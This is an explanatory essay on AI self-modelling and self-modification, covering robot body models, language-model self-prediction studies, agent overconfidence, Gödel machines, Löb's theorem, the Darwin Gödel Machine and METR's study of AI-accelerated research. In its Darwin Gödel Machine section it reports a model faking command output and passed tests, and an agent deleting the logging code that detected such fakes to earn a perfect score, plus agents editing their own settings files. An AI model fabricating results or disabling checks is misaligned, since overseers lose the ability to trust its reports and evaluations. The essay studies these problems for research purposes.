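In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape. The robot compared its motor commands with its sensor readings and searched for a physical model of its body that would explain how the commands produced the readings. It then used that model to find a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised the model and found a different gait.

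Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *On the origins of self-modeling* that the robot relied on a simulator containing the laws of mechanics, so it only had to discover how its own parts fitted together. In 2019 Kwiatkowski and Lipson replaced the simulator with a model learned from data. The model was accurate enough to plan several tasks, but their robot was much simpler than the earlier one.

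The 2022 study, which also involved Boyuan Chen, asked when learning a body model is worth the trouble. It used six simulated robots, from simple ones to a humanoid, and compared two ways of spending the same amount of experience:

1. In direct reinforcement learning, the robot's experience trains a policy for one task.
2. With a self-model, the robot first moves at random, and a network learns to predict how each command changes its joints, speed and tilt. The policy then practises entirely on the network's predictions.

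With 1,000 recorded states, the benefit of the self-model grew with the number of independent ways a robot could move. A linear fit explained 90 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.90). After the four-legged Ant robot had learned to walk, it reused the same self-model to learn to jump, with no new data.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues then tested a real robot with 12 motors, using 6,000 recorded states, or about 60 short runs. They report a 3,000 per cent improvement over direct learning. That figure is less informative than it looks, because the directly trained robot never managed to walk, and almost any gain over such a low score is a large percentage. The 90 per cent figure has the same problem, because the study measured benefit as a percentage of the direct learner's score, and a direct learner with only 1,000 examples probably does worst on the most complicated bodies. Six robots are also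 very few for a claim about complexity in general.

The more modest finding, that a body model reduces the physical practice a robot needs, is well supported. Dreamer's learned world model did the same. The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart here because each robot's surroundings consisted of little more than a floor, so a model of the robot's movements was nearly a model of its whole world. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also suggest that the advantage may help explain the origin of human self-awareness, but their experiments do not test this.

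### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model has more information about itself than an outsider can get by observing it. The test used questions about what the model would say, which it had to answer without writing that out first. For example, a researcher might ask for the second letter of the word the model would add to the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If the model would add "Togo", the correct answer is "o".

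In one experiment, a model was trained on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model was trained on the same examples. On new kinds of question, the first model predicted its own answers better than the second did, which would not be expected if the training data were all that mattered. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

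In a further test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with more training but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time, so they had at least partly changed with its behaviour.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a less interesting possible explanation for the main result, which is that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for this similarity. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' grammar judgments tracked their own sentence probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models.

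Later results also conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on claims about how they would behave if a prompt changed, and the outsider did as well as the model itself. In contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation from another model, even a stronger one. Some of that advantage may come from access to the model's written reasoning, though the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, also showed an advantage.

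### Predicting behaviour across many situations

An agent planning a project benefits more from knowing how often, for example, it will give in when a supplier insists on a false invoice than from knowing the second letter of its answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this sort of self-knowledge in *Strangers to Themselves*, using 12 model set-ups that included versions of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one test, they measured how often a model abandoned correct exam answers in each subject when a user objected, and asked the model to predict those rates.

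The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates over nine such evaluations. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 means the predictions do not help identify where the behaviour is more common.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
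| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The word "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Models gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. The frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying what was particular to themselves.

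In some evaluations, the models all behaved alike, which could explain this result because there was little that was distinctive about each model to know. But on tests of agents that had to follow a policy, nearly all the measurable variation was specific to each model, and self-predictions were still poor. These tests are less conclusive because the models saw only the start of an interaction that could take many turns.

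The results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, whose models had special training and had to predict a few characters. Blandfort and Pawar also tried such training. It improved predictions of the behaviour in the examples, but it also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before the training.

A harness can use whichever forecast is most accurate, and that forecast may come from an outside model, so the harness doesn't need the model to have any private knowledge of itself. When Blandfort and Pawar gave the same record of past behaviour to the model that had produced it and to Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4's predictions were better (0.28 against 0.19).

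### What knowing one's abilities is worth

Suppose an agent loses 4 points for every task it attempts and gains 10 for every success. Half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent succeeds at 80 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones.

| | Easy task | Hard task | Average per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt everything | 8 − 4 = 4 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 1 |
| Attempt only easy tasks | 8 − 4 = 4 | 0 | 2 |

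Knowing which tasks to skip doubles the agent's earnings without making it better at the work. This knowledge helps only because it changes which tasks the agent attempts. If an attempt cost 1 instead of 4, even hard tasks would be worth attempting, so recognising them would gain the agent nothing.

Poor self-knowledge can be worse than none. If the agent recognises each kind of task with probability q and skips whatever it takes to be hard, its average earnings are

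½ × 4q + ½ × (−2) × (1 − q) = 3q − 1

It needs to be right more than two-thirds of the time to beat the policy of attempting everything.

Overconfidence causes a different problem. An attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 40 per cent. An agent that adds 38 percentage points to every estimate puts its chance on a hard task at 58 per cent instead of 20, so it attempts every task. It earns no more than an agent that can't tell easy tasks from hard ones, even though it can tell them apart perfectly. Subtracting 38 points from each estimate would solve the problem.

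### Forecasts on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran this example as an experiment. They offered each language model a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which contracts it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered.

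Every model was overconfident, but most could tell tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail somewhat better than chance. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. It hardly improved at telling good contracts from bad, so most of the gain came from caution. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, which suggests that the estimates were the problem.

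Longer tasks gave the models more evidence about how they were doing, but most made poor use of it. Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 software repairs and asked them to forecast their success again after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned in writing did not make better forecasts than the others.

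*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with newer models on 100 harder repairs. For each repair, a second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work started or after reading the finished code. The last two columns give the probability that this second agent rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance level).

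| Model | True success | Estimate afterwards | Telling success from failure, before | Telling success from failure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

In the example with easy and hard tasks, the break-even accuracy of two-thirds corresponds to a score of 0.6 on this scale. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly above 0.6 before starting, but with only 100 tasks, neither score is clearly different from chance.

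Oddly, forecasts made before the work seemed better than those made after it. The difference appeared in all three models but was too small to be statistically reliable. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code reassures the reviewer. In one case, the agent initially put the chance of success at 45 per cent because it didn't know the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy-looking solution, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82 per cent, but the solution failed.

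Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad code, so subtracting a fixed amount would have worked as well. The other two models lowered theirs more for bad code, which suggests that they found some real faults. But the reviewers couldn't run the code, and an agent that can run tests has a much better way to check its work than introspection.

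These tests predate GPT-6 Astra, and better models might forecast better. In the tests by Barkan and colleagues, successive Claude models improved at forecasting on short tasks, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

### Noticing that one's own settings are the problem

An agent may also need to use facts about itself without being prompted. Fronsdal and Lindner (2024) tested this in *MISR* by giving agents tasks with a hidden obstacle. For example, an agent has to solve a long series of sums but can send only a limited number of messages. The limit is in a settings file the agent can edit, so it must realise that the limit applies to it, find the file and raise the number before it runs out.

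Other tasks tested whether an agent would:

- shorten its own response time to meet a deadline
- repair a faulty calculator program that it had to use
- explore a computer system to find out what it didn't know
- notice how its scores of other agents' work affected the scores it received

Each task came in several versions with fewer and fewer hints. In the hardest settings tasks, an edit that broke the rules in an accompanying file would irreversibly shut the agent down.

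The tested models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open model Gemma 2. None passed the hardest versions, even with ten attempts at each task. Fronsdal and Lindner blamed a lack of self-reasoning, since the best models could usually solve the sums and puzzles on their own. But those models completed only about half of the settings tasks even when the instructions told them exactly what to change. Some failures must therefore have come from difficulty making the change, not from failing to see that it was necessary.

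The results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, agents also struggled with long computer tasks that did not involve reasoning about themselves. The models of 2026 are far better at finding and editing files.

### Deciding when to plan

A much narrower form of self-knowledge is to know when further thought is worth its cost. SR²AM, a system from May 2026, makes this decision at every turn. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, describe three parts, all within one language model:

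1. The configurator decides whether to make a new plan, continue with the current one or act without planning.
2. If the configurator asks for a plan, the planner writes out possible actions and the situation it expects after each.
3. The actor works out the details and calls a tool, such as a web search.

The researchers trained SR²AM on examples of another model's reasoning, in which a language model had marked where planning was needed and written the plans. They then used reinforcement learning. Across 11 tests of mathematics, science, data analysis and web research, the larger version averaged 71.3 per cent and used 25.8 to 95.3 per cent fewer reasoning tokens than other strong agents of similar size. The best of these agents, MiroThinker, averaged 74.2 per cent with about twice as many tokens as SR²AM.

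Little of that saving came from deciding when to plan. When Deng and colleagues trained a version that couldn't skip planning, average use rose from 4,925 tokens to 5,451, so skipping saved about 10 per cent. A version trained on the original reasoning, with no added plans or decisions, used only 3,844 tokens and scored 65.3 per cent. At that stage, the full three-part design scored slightly higher, at 66.6 per cent, but used about 28 per cent more tokens.

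The structure may have helped more during reinforcement learning. After that training, a smaller version had a success rate of 56.2 per cent, compared with 47.6 per cent for the same base model without the structure, and used about a third fewer tokens. It had also started with extra training examples, which may explain part of its lead.

Reinforcement learning increased the average length of SR²AM's plans by 22.8 per cent, but on most turns the model still planned only one step ahead. The share of turns with a plan of two or more steps rose from about 5 to 15 per cent, and the model skipped planning on about 14 per cent of turns. Deng and colleagues didn't check whether the configurator skipped planning on the right turns, so it isn't clear how well the model detects when it needs to plan.

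### The time it takes to simulate oneself

An agent could not save time by replacing these rough forecasts with a perfect model of its own behaviour. To predict its decision exactly by simulation, it would have to go through every step that leads to the decision, and by then it would have made it.

The problem is worse if the agent consults the simulation while deciding. Let S be the time the simulation takes and W the time for everything else, so that a decision takes

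T = S + W

An exact step-by-step simulation on the same hardware takes at least as long as the decision it simulates, so S must be at least T. Since T equals S + W, S would have to be at least S + W, which is impossible if W is more than zero. The simulation would have to contain a simulation of itself, and so on without end.

If an agent could reliably predict its decisions in fewer steps than it takes to make them, it could use the faster method to make them, and the argument would then apply to that method. A useful self-model therefore has to leave out details. For example, it might predict only that the agent fails at half of all eight-hour tasks, which requires no simulation.

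The limit applies to computing time, but there are other reasons to simulate besides saving time. Rehearsing a telephone call takes a manager as long as the real call, but the manager can start again after saying something foolish. Much of a long project is also waiting, and a simulation can skip a six-week wait for an installer, although it then needs a world model to predict what the installer will do.

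Binder and colleagues suspect that their models answered by a short self-simulation, first working out the answer internally and then identifying its second letter. The models failed when the question depended on a long output, as when they had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. A model that had to simulate its answer without writing it down would be expected to fail in this way, but the experiment did not show how the models reached their predictions.

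### A planner with no self-model

An agent may be able to plan without any model of its own decisions. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, defines such a planner from three ingredients:

- a record, o, of past states, actions and results
- a learned model, L, that uses this record to predict the next state after any action
- a reward function, R

At each step, the planner finds the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward from the current state under L's predictions. It takes that policy's first action, adds the result to the record and updates L. Like the Bellman equation, this procedure assumes the planner will take the best available action at every future step, rather than predicting what it will actually decide.

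Holtman shows that one could add a self-model, M. The record contains the agent's past actions and their results, so a second learning program could use it to approximate the agent's policy. But none of the planners in the paper uses M.

This is consistent with the robot experiments, because Holtman counts sensors and motors as part of the environment. A robot's model of its legs therefore belongs in L, which leaves out only the program that makes the decisions. L can also include knowledge of the robot's abilities. In the example with easy and hard tasks, if L predicts that attempting a hard task leads to success 20 per cent of the time, the planner would skip hard tasks without a separate model of its own competence.

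The design's weakness is that it assumes the agent will make the best choice at every later step, which a real agent may not do. For example, the furniture-buying agent planned as if it would never forget the condition "buy only new items". With even a crude model of its own forgetfulness, it could have taken precautions at the start.

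## Agents that reason about and rewrite themselves

Holtman's planner improves its model of the world but never changes the program that makes its decisions. Self-referential reasoning, in which a system reasons about its own reasoning or code, includes deciding whether to change that program. This is unusually long-horizon planning, because changing the program affects every later decision, including decisions about further changes.

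### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected reward. The program starts with a solver and a proof searcher, both written by people. The solver acts in the world and may be any ordinary reinforcement learning program, while the proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for useful rewrites.

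The proof searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it takes as true. They cover:

- what each instruction does to the computer's memory
- how rewards and costs arise
- how the environment may respond to the machine's actions
- the machine's own starting code
- the standard rules of arithmetic, logic and probability

Putting the code inside its own axioms is not circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing itself. A final axiom defines the goal, or utility, usually as the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life:

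u = expected value of [ r(now) + … + r(end) ]

The searcher produces pairs, each made up of a candidate rewrite and a proof. It is looking for a proof of this statement about some moment t:

u(switch to the candidate at t) > u(do not switch at t)

When it finds one, a checking routine confirms that there is still time to switch, and the candidate takes over. The new code may replace the solver, the axioms or the proof searcher. It may even replace the goal, but only if the change scores better under the old goal.

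The machine searches for proofs by running short programs that generate them. In phase i of the search, a program of length n, written in a language with K instructions, runs for 2ⁱ × K⁻ⁿ steps. If the language has two instructions, a program three instructions long runs for 128 steps in phase 10, and one ten instructions long runs for a single step. Longer programs start running in later phases.

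If some program can produce the required proof in f steps, the search takes at most a constant times f steps. But that constant is proportional to 1 ÷ P, where P is the probability of producing that program by choosing instructions at random. For a program of 50 instructions drawn from 16 kinds, 1 ÷ P is about 10⁶⁰. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 10⁴² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The machine could speed up its own search, but only after finding a proof by the slow method.

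### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite a Gödel machine makes is "globally optimal". The proof depends on how the value of not switching to a rewrite is defined. If the machine doesn't switch, its searcher keeps running and may find something better, so the value of not switching includes those later chances. For example, if a rewrite that deletes the searcher is worth 5 and continuing to search is worth 7, the machine can't prove that switching is better, so it keeps searching.

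The theorem is narrower than "globally optimal" suggests. It holds only relative to the axioms, the goal and the original searcher, and assumes the axioms are consistent. It would also be true of a machine that never found a proof and so never changed.

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the Gödel machine must ignore some real improvements because it can't prove them. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. This reply is unconvincing because engineers constantly adopt changes they have tested but not proved.

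The larger practical difficulty is writing the axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. A tool designed for one set-up can confuse an agent in another, depending on how the agent's language model was trained, even though adding the tool seems like an obvious improvement. Nobody has axioms from which to prove what effect the tool would have. Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, because these axioms are missing and the search takes too much computation.

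### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Another problem would remain even with perfect axioms and unlimited computing power. Martin Löb proved the relevant theorem in 1955. It concerns any formal system, T, that contains arithmetic and can therefore express statements about its own proofs. If T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true", then T can already prove X. In symbols, with □X for "T proves X":

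if T proves (□X → X), then T proves X

T can't prove the statement "if T proves X, then X is true" for every X. If it could, it would prove the statement for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained in 2013 why this matters for self-modification. Suppose agent A is running an office move and may hand over to a successor, B. Both must stay within budget.

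1. A takes an action only if T proves that the action keeps the move within budget. Handing over to B is an action of this kind.
2. B uses the same rule and the same system, T.
3. A can read B's code, so it can prove "if B takes an action, then T proves that the action stays within budget".
4. To approve B, A must prove "if B takes an action, then the action stays within budget".
5. Getting from step 3 to step 4 requires "if T proves that the action stays within budget, then it does".
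6. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it can already prove stay within budget.

A would therefore have to approve each of B's possible actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find plans A hasn't considered. The same argument applies if B is an exact copy of A, or A itself at a later time.

The obstacle affects only agents that require proof, and only when they rely on a general guarantee about the successor's conclusions. A Gödel machine compares two futures, so it might approve a faster proof searcher because that leaves more computing time for the solver. It would have more trouble proving the benefit of finding rewrites sooner, because that depends on whether the later proofs lead to real improvements.

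### Three ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus "everything T₀ proves is true", and so on. An agent using T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄, which can trust one that uses T₃. But every generation can prove less than the last, and even if the first agent uses T₁₀₀₀, the sequence eventually reaches an agent that uses T₀ and can't approve a successor this way.

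Probabilistic reflection replaces proof with degrees of belief. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a system can assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, without contradiction. If it gives a statement a probability of 0.7, it can assign probability 1 to the claim that this value lies between 0.699 and 0.701, or in any narrower range around 0.7, but not to the claim that it is exactly 0.7. The result proves that a suitable set of probabilities exists but doesn't show how to compute it.

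Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a computable procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on the statements, and keeps adjusting them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor comes to trust its own future beliefs, so if it learned that it would later give a statement a probability above 0.9, it would tend to do so now. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, so it may be wrong about any particular question for a very long time, and the procedure is far too slow for practical use. It also produces only beliefs, so an agent would still need a rule for choosing actions.

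Unlimited trust in successors would also cause trouble. In 2014, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described an agent that puts off an important task because it can prove that its successor will do it. Each successor reasons the same way, so the task never gets done.

### Why AIXI has no model of itself

AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, can't represent the question of whether to trust a successor. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, weights each one, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. It generally needs unlimited computing power.

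AIXI is defined as separate from its environment. It sends actions and receives observations and rewards, and each of its hypotheses is a program that turns actions into observations and rewards. None of these hypotheses describes the process that chooses the actions. AIXI could learn that rewards stop when a hammer hits a certain computer, but it could not represent that this computer makes its decisions, so it would plan as if it could keep acting after the blow.

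AIXI can't be part of one of its own hypotheses either, because they are all computable and it is not. Hutter's computable version, AIXI(t,l), considers programs of up to l bits that take up to t steps per decision, but Schmidhuber gives its own running time as roughly t × 2ˡ steps. With l = 100, that is about 10³⁰ times the limit for each program, so none of them could simulate the whole system.

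A Gödel machine avoids this problem because its axioms describe its own code and hardware. Fallenstein and colleagues later gave AIXI-like agents a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can also consult it. Such agents can reason about environments containing agents like themselves, but no computer can implement the oracle exactly.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

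The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) replaces proof with testing. Zhang and colleagues started it with one coding agent, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) in a simple harness with two tools. One ran commands, and the other could change a file only by overwriting all of it. The system then went through 80 rounds of this cycle:

1. It selects a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
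3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents get another 140.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

[ 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) ] × [ 1 ÷ (1 + number of working children) ]

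An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that scores 40 per cent and has no children has a weight of about 0.27, so the system picks it nearly three times as often. The system therefore directs effort to good agents that it has not yet explored much.

The DGM ran separately on two sets of tasks. SWE-bench consists of repairs to real Python projects, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the initial agent, which was deliberately basic, scored 20 per cent, and the best agent the DGM produced scored 50 per cent. Its improvements included a tool for replacing part of a file, repeated attempts at each task, and a second model to choose the best attempt. OpenHands, a human-designed coding agent that used the same language model, scored 51 per cent on the same 200 tasks.

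On Polyglot, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on 50 of its tasks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The smaller gain is the better estimate, because picking the best of dozens of agents on a short test favours lucky ones.

### How much the self-editing contributed

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
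|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Complete DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row shows the test of self-reference, in which the program making the edits never improved. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, and letting agents edit themselves added another 11. The ten-point difference on Polyglot amounts to five tasks and could easily be partly luck.

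The archive seems to matter more. Nearly half of the new agents in the complete DGM could no longer edit code, and without an archive the system can build only on its most recent working version. Two ancestors of the agent that eventually scored highest on SWE-bench, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. The DGM did not have to foresee that they would have better descendants, as a planner would, because it kept the worse agents and created new ones from them. This was practical because each agent was a copy in an isolated environment, so a bad change wasted only computing time.

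A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 each for the version with a fixed editor and the version without an archive.

The SWE-bench agent also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the starting agent. The Polyglot agent, which the DGM had developed with o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues present both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot gain of about one point is weak evidence.

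### Removing the evidence

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment aimed at stopping agents from inventing results. When given a very long record, Claude sometimes wrote out a command and its output, including passed tests, without running anything. The researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record of every real command. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the agent lost points for faking a command.

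After 150 rounds, one agent had a perfect score of 2.0 but had not solved the problem. Despite instructions not to change the markers, it had removed the code that logged them, so the checking program found no fakes. Another agent made a real improvement and scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the functions.

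The main experiment had a similar weakness. When o1 proposed improvements, it could see the private tests for the failed task, so it could have suggested writing the answers into the agent. Zhang and colleagues read the changes and found no sign of this. The gains on other benchmarks also make it a less likely explanation for the improvement.

### Later self-editing agents

The DGM could rewrite only its harness. Its language model stayed the same, and it could not change the rules for selecting parents or keeping the archive. It also relied on the assumption that an agent better at programming tasks will be better at improving itself.

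The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) addresses that assumption. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by "clade-level metaproductivity", a measure of an agent's whole line of descendants. Suppose one agent scores 50 per cent and its children score 45, while another scores 40 and its children score 55. The DGM's score ranks the first agent higher, but a measure based on descendants would rank the second higher. Such a measure is closer to the Gödel machine's criterion, which values a rewrite partly by the later rewrites it makes possible.

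Live-SWE-Agent, also from 2025, modifies itself while it works, mainly by creating new tools during a repair. Hyperagents (2026) goes further than the DGM by making the modification procedure itself editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Hyperagents with better performance in several fields. Gödel Agent could already edit its own modification procedure in 2024, so the DGM's fixed procedure was a design choice. Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed because searching for better procedures could take far more computing power.

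### METR's study of Anthropic

Much larger changes to AI systems come from companies that train new models, and those companies increasingly use AI in that work. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to confidential data and about 15 interviews. The main measure in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's models had improved on the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

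METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the rise, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates of the acceleration ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Infobae adds METR's warning that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later pace look faster.

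Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The public evidence is therefore stronger for the finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up than for the 80 per cent attributed to AI.

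Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this estimate as very weak evidence, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with a doubling of productivity for the whole company. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

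People still directed the research, mostly using the models as assistants. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

In this acceleration, as Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, each model does part of the work on the next, which then arrives sooner and does more. Unlike an agent planning its own redesign, a model in this loop doesn't have to understand itself, predict what its successor will decide or prove that the successor is trustworthy. One copy may fix a data-processing program while another analyses an experiment, and people decide what to train. Progress can therefore speed up a great deal without any advance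 in self-referential planning.

People must then use tests to judge whether a successor can be trusted. Rodriguez points out that each cycle leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build the next.

### Proof and testing as grounds for self-change

No known method can produce a complete Gödel machine. Proof is more practical for small changes with an exact specification. For example, an agent might prove that a faster sorting routine always returns the same result as the old one. GPT-5.6 Sol has written proofs that planning programs solve every valid task in a domain, and a separate program checked the proofs. Proofs like these would be most useful for changes that are hard to reverse or could cause serious harm. They would do little to improve an agent's judgement about installers and landlords, because nobody can specify good judgement exactly.

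Agents can already improve their own harnesses by testing changes to them, and the DGM's results suggest that this is useful where a program can score the results and failed versions do no harm. It is less clear that the agent making the edits must itself change, since most of the gain on SWE-bench came even when that agent stayed fixed. The DGM also has not changed its own language model, a step left for later work.

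Tests are poor at ruling out rare failures. To be 95 per cent confident that a rewritten agent fails disastrously less than once in 1,000 tasks, a developer needs about 3,000 tests in a row without a disaster. At the DGM's cost of about $6 per SWE-bench task, these tests would cost roughly $17,500 for a single rewrite, and the result would be weak evidence about tasks unlike those tested.

The agent must also be unable to interfere with the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving such systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and stop it. If the markers had been in that part, the agent with the perfect score couldn't have deleted them. But a protected part would give up the defining feature of the Gödel machine, whose optimality theorem depends on the machine being able to rewrite all of its code.
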